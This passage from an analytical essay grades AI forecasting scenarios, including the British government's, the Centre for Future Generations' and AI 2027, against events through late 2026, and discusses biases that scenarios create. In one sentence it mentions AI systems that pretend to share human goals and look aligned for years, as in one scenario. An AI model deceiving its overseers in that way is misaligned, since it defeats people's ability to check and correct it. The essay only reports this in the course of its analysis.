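Open Frontier has a lower capability score because AI improved so much in the meantime. In 2023 the Government Office for Science treated moderately capable AI as a continuation of progress, but by 2026 it treated a similar scenario as a slowdown. By then, AI had already improved too much for "somewhat" to describe it in 2030, and the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also points to a doubling of the largest technology firms' capital spending between 2023 and 2025, a shift in American policy from safety to growth, and DeepSeek's release in January 2025, which it says ended America's uncontested lead.

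Merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off looks like a mistake. The office combined them because they overlapped, but Unpredictable Advanced AI was the only 2023 scenario with both highly capable AI and open models. In the new Take-Off, leading developers stop publishing their weights, so the 2026 set has no scenario with both fast progress and widely shared control, although open models were by then only months behind the frontier.

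The office did better at naming the factors that mattered. When it reviewed its five critical uncertainties for the new edition, it kept all of them with small adjustments. This is only mild evidence in its favour, because the office was judging its own work and categories as broad as capability and geopolitics are likely to stay relevant.

The evidence that the scenarios influenced decisions is weaker still. The office reports that departments used them widely and that demand for them is regular, but a document can be widely used without changing anyone's mind. The 2023 set listed stronger international collaboration among its "low regret" measures, yet at the 2025 AI summit Britain and the US were the only participants that refused to sign the joint principles. Ministers may have had good reasons, but they evidently did not treat collaboration as a low-regret measure.

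### Eighteen months of the European scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its scenarios in July 2025 and dated many of the events in them, so its claims about late 2025 and 2026 can be checked. Plateau has been the least accurate scenario. In it, general-purpose agents stay slow, expensive and easily distracted, and progress has levelled off by late 2026 amid a shortage of investment.

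Neither the stall in AI progress nor the funding drought happened. AI's 50% time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve between two models released ten weeks apart, and its success rate on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in nine months. External funding for AI companies grew by 40% in 2024 and by over 200% in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. That shortfall could worry investors, but it falls far short of a funding drought.

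Plateau was more accurate about how people use AI. CFG expected coding agents to be routine in software teams by mid-2026 and businesses to need years to fit AI into complicated processes. The first has happened, and American surveys support the second, since most firms that have adopted AI still use it for only one or two functions. The scenario is still a useful account of slow adoption, even though the stall it described did not come.

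The other scenarios had a mixed record.

| Scenario | CFG's dated claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | By the end of 2025, a company in one EU country almost matches the frontier | In June 2026 the British office named only American and Chinese companies as leading frontier developers |
| Big AI | In early 2026, the leading American open-weight company starts keeping its best models closed | Meta has kept its Muse Spark model closed |
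| Big AI | By early 2027, Chinese companies are more than a year behind | Most estimates for 2026 are between four and nine months |
| Arms Race | In the second half of 2026, the US president starts a secret project with the three leading developers | No public sign, though a secret project might not leave one |
| Take-off | In February 2026, new agents bring a major leap in software engineering | Claude Opus 4.6 reached the twelve-hour mark that month |
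| Take-off | By mid-2026, AI makes overall innovation at leading companies 1.5 times as fast | METR's estimates for Anthropic in October imply about 1.7 times |

Take-off has matched the speed of progress most closely so far. Its February leap is an impressive match, although its agents do in hours what used to take a team of engineers days, which the real ones could not do reliably. The two good matches could also be partly luck, since the five stories make dozens of claims. The set as a whole passes the test of including something like late 2026, with fast progress, several close American competitors and capable open Chinese models. A government that had prepared only for Plateau would have been badly surprised.

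### From "What 2026 looks like" to "AI 2027"

Some scenarios follow a single future in enough detail that critics can grade them almost like forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical claims held up well. Kokotajlo described text predictors that become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, and then act as agents. He also expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant.

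Nardo also counts as a success the prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. CFG's estimate for the largest run completed that year is nine times higher, so whether the prediction succeeded depends on which runs are counted. Kokotajlo's claims about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks forecasters did well on capabilities because they extrapolated straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that no comparable method exists for politics.

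Kokotajlo and several co-authors from the AI Futures Project published his next scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company as AI automates coding and then all of AI research, ending in superintelligence during 2027. The scenario describes the path they thought most likely, which is not the same as their median forecast. If someone gives a 25% chance to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 40% to all later years together, with no single later year above 25%, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median is in 2029. A reader who takes such a scenario as a median forecast will expect events too early.

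In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) checked their own scenario. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real events relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The last row of the table comes from Benjamin Todd's later scoring.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
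| Annualised revenue of the leading company, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points from 72%, while the scenario had it rising 13, so it moved at 19% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, and they did not want to give compute that much weight. One of their graphs also contained an error. METR's measurements were moving at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model.

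The scenario's take-off starts 21 months after publication and ends at 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, so the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the pace to about 75%, which would move the take-off to between August 2027 and December 2028. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of a constant pace, because the whole scenario is about a change of pace.

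The authors' expectations have moved in both directions since publication. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that their timelines became longer during 2025. The later dates in the table come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Date of the forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
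| April 2025, in *AI 2027* | AI that codes better than the best people | March 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than its human researchers | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the authors: probably in 2027 |

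The last change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part of this speedup due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Nine months earlier, the same group had concluded that the world was well behind the scenario. A ministry that relaxed in February would have had to reverse itself in November, so an early assessment is a poor reason to drop a scenario.

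The authors graded their own predictions, which can lead to lenient grades, although they published every prediction and its result. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an outside check in which AI agents collect evidence for and against each claim and a person approves every change of status. The two assessments are not fully independent, because the tracker uses the authors' grades as one of its reference points. Neither assessment can settle the claims about alignment, because AI systems that only pretend to share human goals can look aligned for years, as they do in CFG's Take-off.

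Several of these scenarios predicted that control of AI would be more concentrated than it has been so far. The leader in *AI 2027* was further ahead of its rivals than any real company, and in Big AI, China fell more than a year behind. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades another widely read forecast, from 2024, and marks as wrong its claim that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give the US a durable lead. These are only a few cases, and a take-off could still prove the predictions right, but planners who borrow from such scenarios should add a version in which the race stays close.

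### Which way forecasters have erred

Forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

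Todd expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

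Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread percentages. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that doubles its score every few months seems to barely improve at first and then suddenly passes most of the test.

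Some forecasts were out of date within two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on 14 January, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, which is 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings she had expected for the whole year. The measurement is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

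A single wrong assumption can cause most of a forecast's error. According to a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 compute model, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the model came close on spending growth and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243, a 65-fold difference that getting the other inputs right could not offset.

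These errors underestimated progress, so a planner who built a middle scenario for 2026 from the median forecasts of early 2025 would have needed to make it faster. Adding equally unlikely extremes on both sides would have left the middle where it was. The shift towards faster progress applies much more to capabilities and revenue than to the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

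One reason not to overcorrect is that the forecasts cover one short period and many missed for the same reason, so they are closer to one mistake than to dozens. Another is that some forecasts overestimated progress. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Todd estimates that the real world has moved at 70–90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, although he still ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

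### What a vivid story does to judgement

People sometimes judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The typical answer was 0.14%. They asked other forecasters at the same conference about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, because every future with both events also includes the break.

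CFG's Diplomacy scenario, in which an AI accident leads to a ban on releasing more capable models, could have the same effect. Suppose the chance of such an accident by 2029 is 10%, and the chance of a ban is 30% if the accident happens and 2% if it does not.

P(accident and ban) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%

P(ban) = 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 4.8%

The story can never be more likely than the ban itself, but a reader who has just followed the rogue agent from server to server might easily give the story a 10% chance. Scenarios can also correct an oversight. An official who had never considered an accident might have put the chance of a ban at 2%. After reading the story, the official should raise that estimate to 4.8%, but risks raising it much further.

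People asked for a range that probably contains some unknown number usually make the range too narrow. In experiments published in 1993, the business scholar Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students generally widened their ranges after working with scenarios. He thought scenarios countered one bias with another, since the appeal of a good story made people take seriously possibilities they had ruled out through overconfidence.

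Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts for two decades, found that working through scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered scenarios for the possible futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and usually forecast better than others. Their open-mindedness made them better at seeing how each scenario could come true.

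These results are consistent because scenarios make more futures seem possible, which helps people who were too sure of one future but harms people who must divide a budget by likelihood. Planners can reduce the harm by writing down their probabilities before they read the scenarios and checking afterwards that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures still add up to 100%. CFG and the British office avoid numbers, which hides inflated probabilities but doesn't prevent them.

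### Whether the method improves results

There is surprisingly little evidence that scenarios help organisations do better, given how long the method has existed. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared firms in the water and IT consulting industries and found some association between scenario planning and financial performance, but no clear pattern. Well-run firms may be more likely to try scenarios, so even a strong association would not show that scenarios helped. Meissner and Wulf tested the method more directly in a 2013 experiment with management students and found that scenario planning made their decisions less sensitive to how the researchers worded a problem. But the students' decisions had no consequences and were much simpler than those involved in national AI policy.

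A fair test of scenarios would give them to a random selection of departments, have every department write plans, and compare how well the plans worked years later. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. Sarma and colleagues find a similar lack of testing in AI forecasting, where few forecasts have reached the dates they cover and outsiders have not validated the most influential models. They want institutions independent of AI companies to systematically compare predictions with outcomes.

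### Like-minded experts and late publication

Agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence when the same people contributed to them. CFG took advice and compute limits from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and also helped to analyse the survey of 2025 forecasts. CFG's Take-off scenario and *AI 2027* are therefore closer to one view of a take-off than to two independent ones.

A single scenario can also hide disagreement among the forecasters behind it, because it has to pick one date where a range of forecasts could show several. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The scenario has them arriving 23 months after publication, and tripling that gives a date around the start of 2031. The like-minded group has still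 predicted the speed of AI progress better than the more varied superforecasters, so adding outsiders would not necessarily have improved its dates. It might have helped more with politics and competition, where the scenarios were weaker.

Slow publication can also make scenarios out of date. GO-Science dated its first report January 2024 but published it in April 2025. Over those 15 months, AI's time horizon would have grown more than fourfold even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, and DeepSeek's release came three months before the report was published. GO-Science had warned that parts of the scenarios might soon be out of date. In 2026 it tried to make its scenarios last longer by describing what people can still do better than AI in 2030 instead of the features of particular models. This probably helps, but it also leaves fewer details to check later.

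### Scenarios that change what they describe

Publishing a scenario can make it less likely to happen. If a story about stolen model weights persuades a company to improve its security and nobody steals them, the warning may have prevented the theft. Suppose the improvements cut the risk of theft from 40% to 10%. A theft would then be unlikely, so the fact that none occurred would be almost no evidence on whether the original 40% was right.

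The British scenarios deliberately assume no new action by the British government, though GO-Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If the scenarios succeed in prompting the government to act, the future should differ from all of them. Lifland and colleagues' latest dates likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although *AI 2027* could help cause one.

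Believing a scenario can also make it more likely to happen. In CFG's Arms Race scenario, two governments race because each believes AI will decide which of them is militarily superior. A minister who finds this convincing has a reason to start racing. Similarly, a forecast of rapid progress can attract investment that speeds up progress. Sarma and colleagues include this feedback among the problems of validating AI forecasts. Its strength is unclear, because companies and governments had many other reasons to invest and compete.

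Scenario writers can make their work easier to judge later by publishing with it a list of the decisions they hope to change and what they would expect to happen if nobody changed them. A critic in 2030 could then check whether anyone acted on the warning, and if a predicted catastrophe didn't happen, count that against the scenario only if nobody did.
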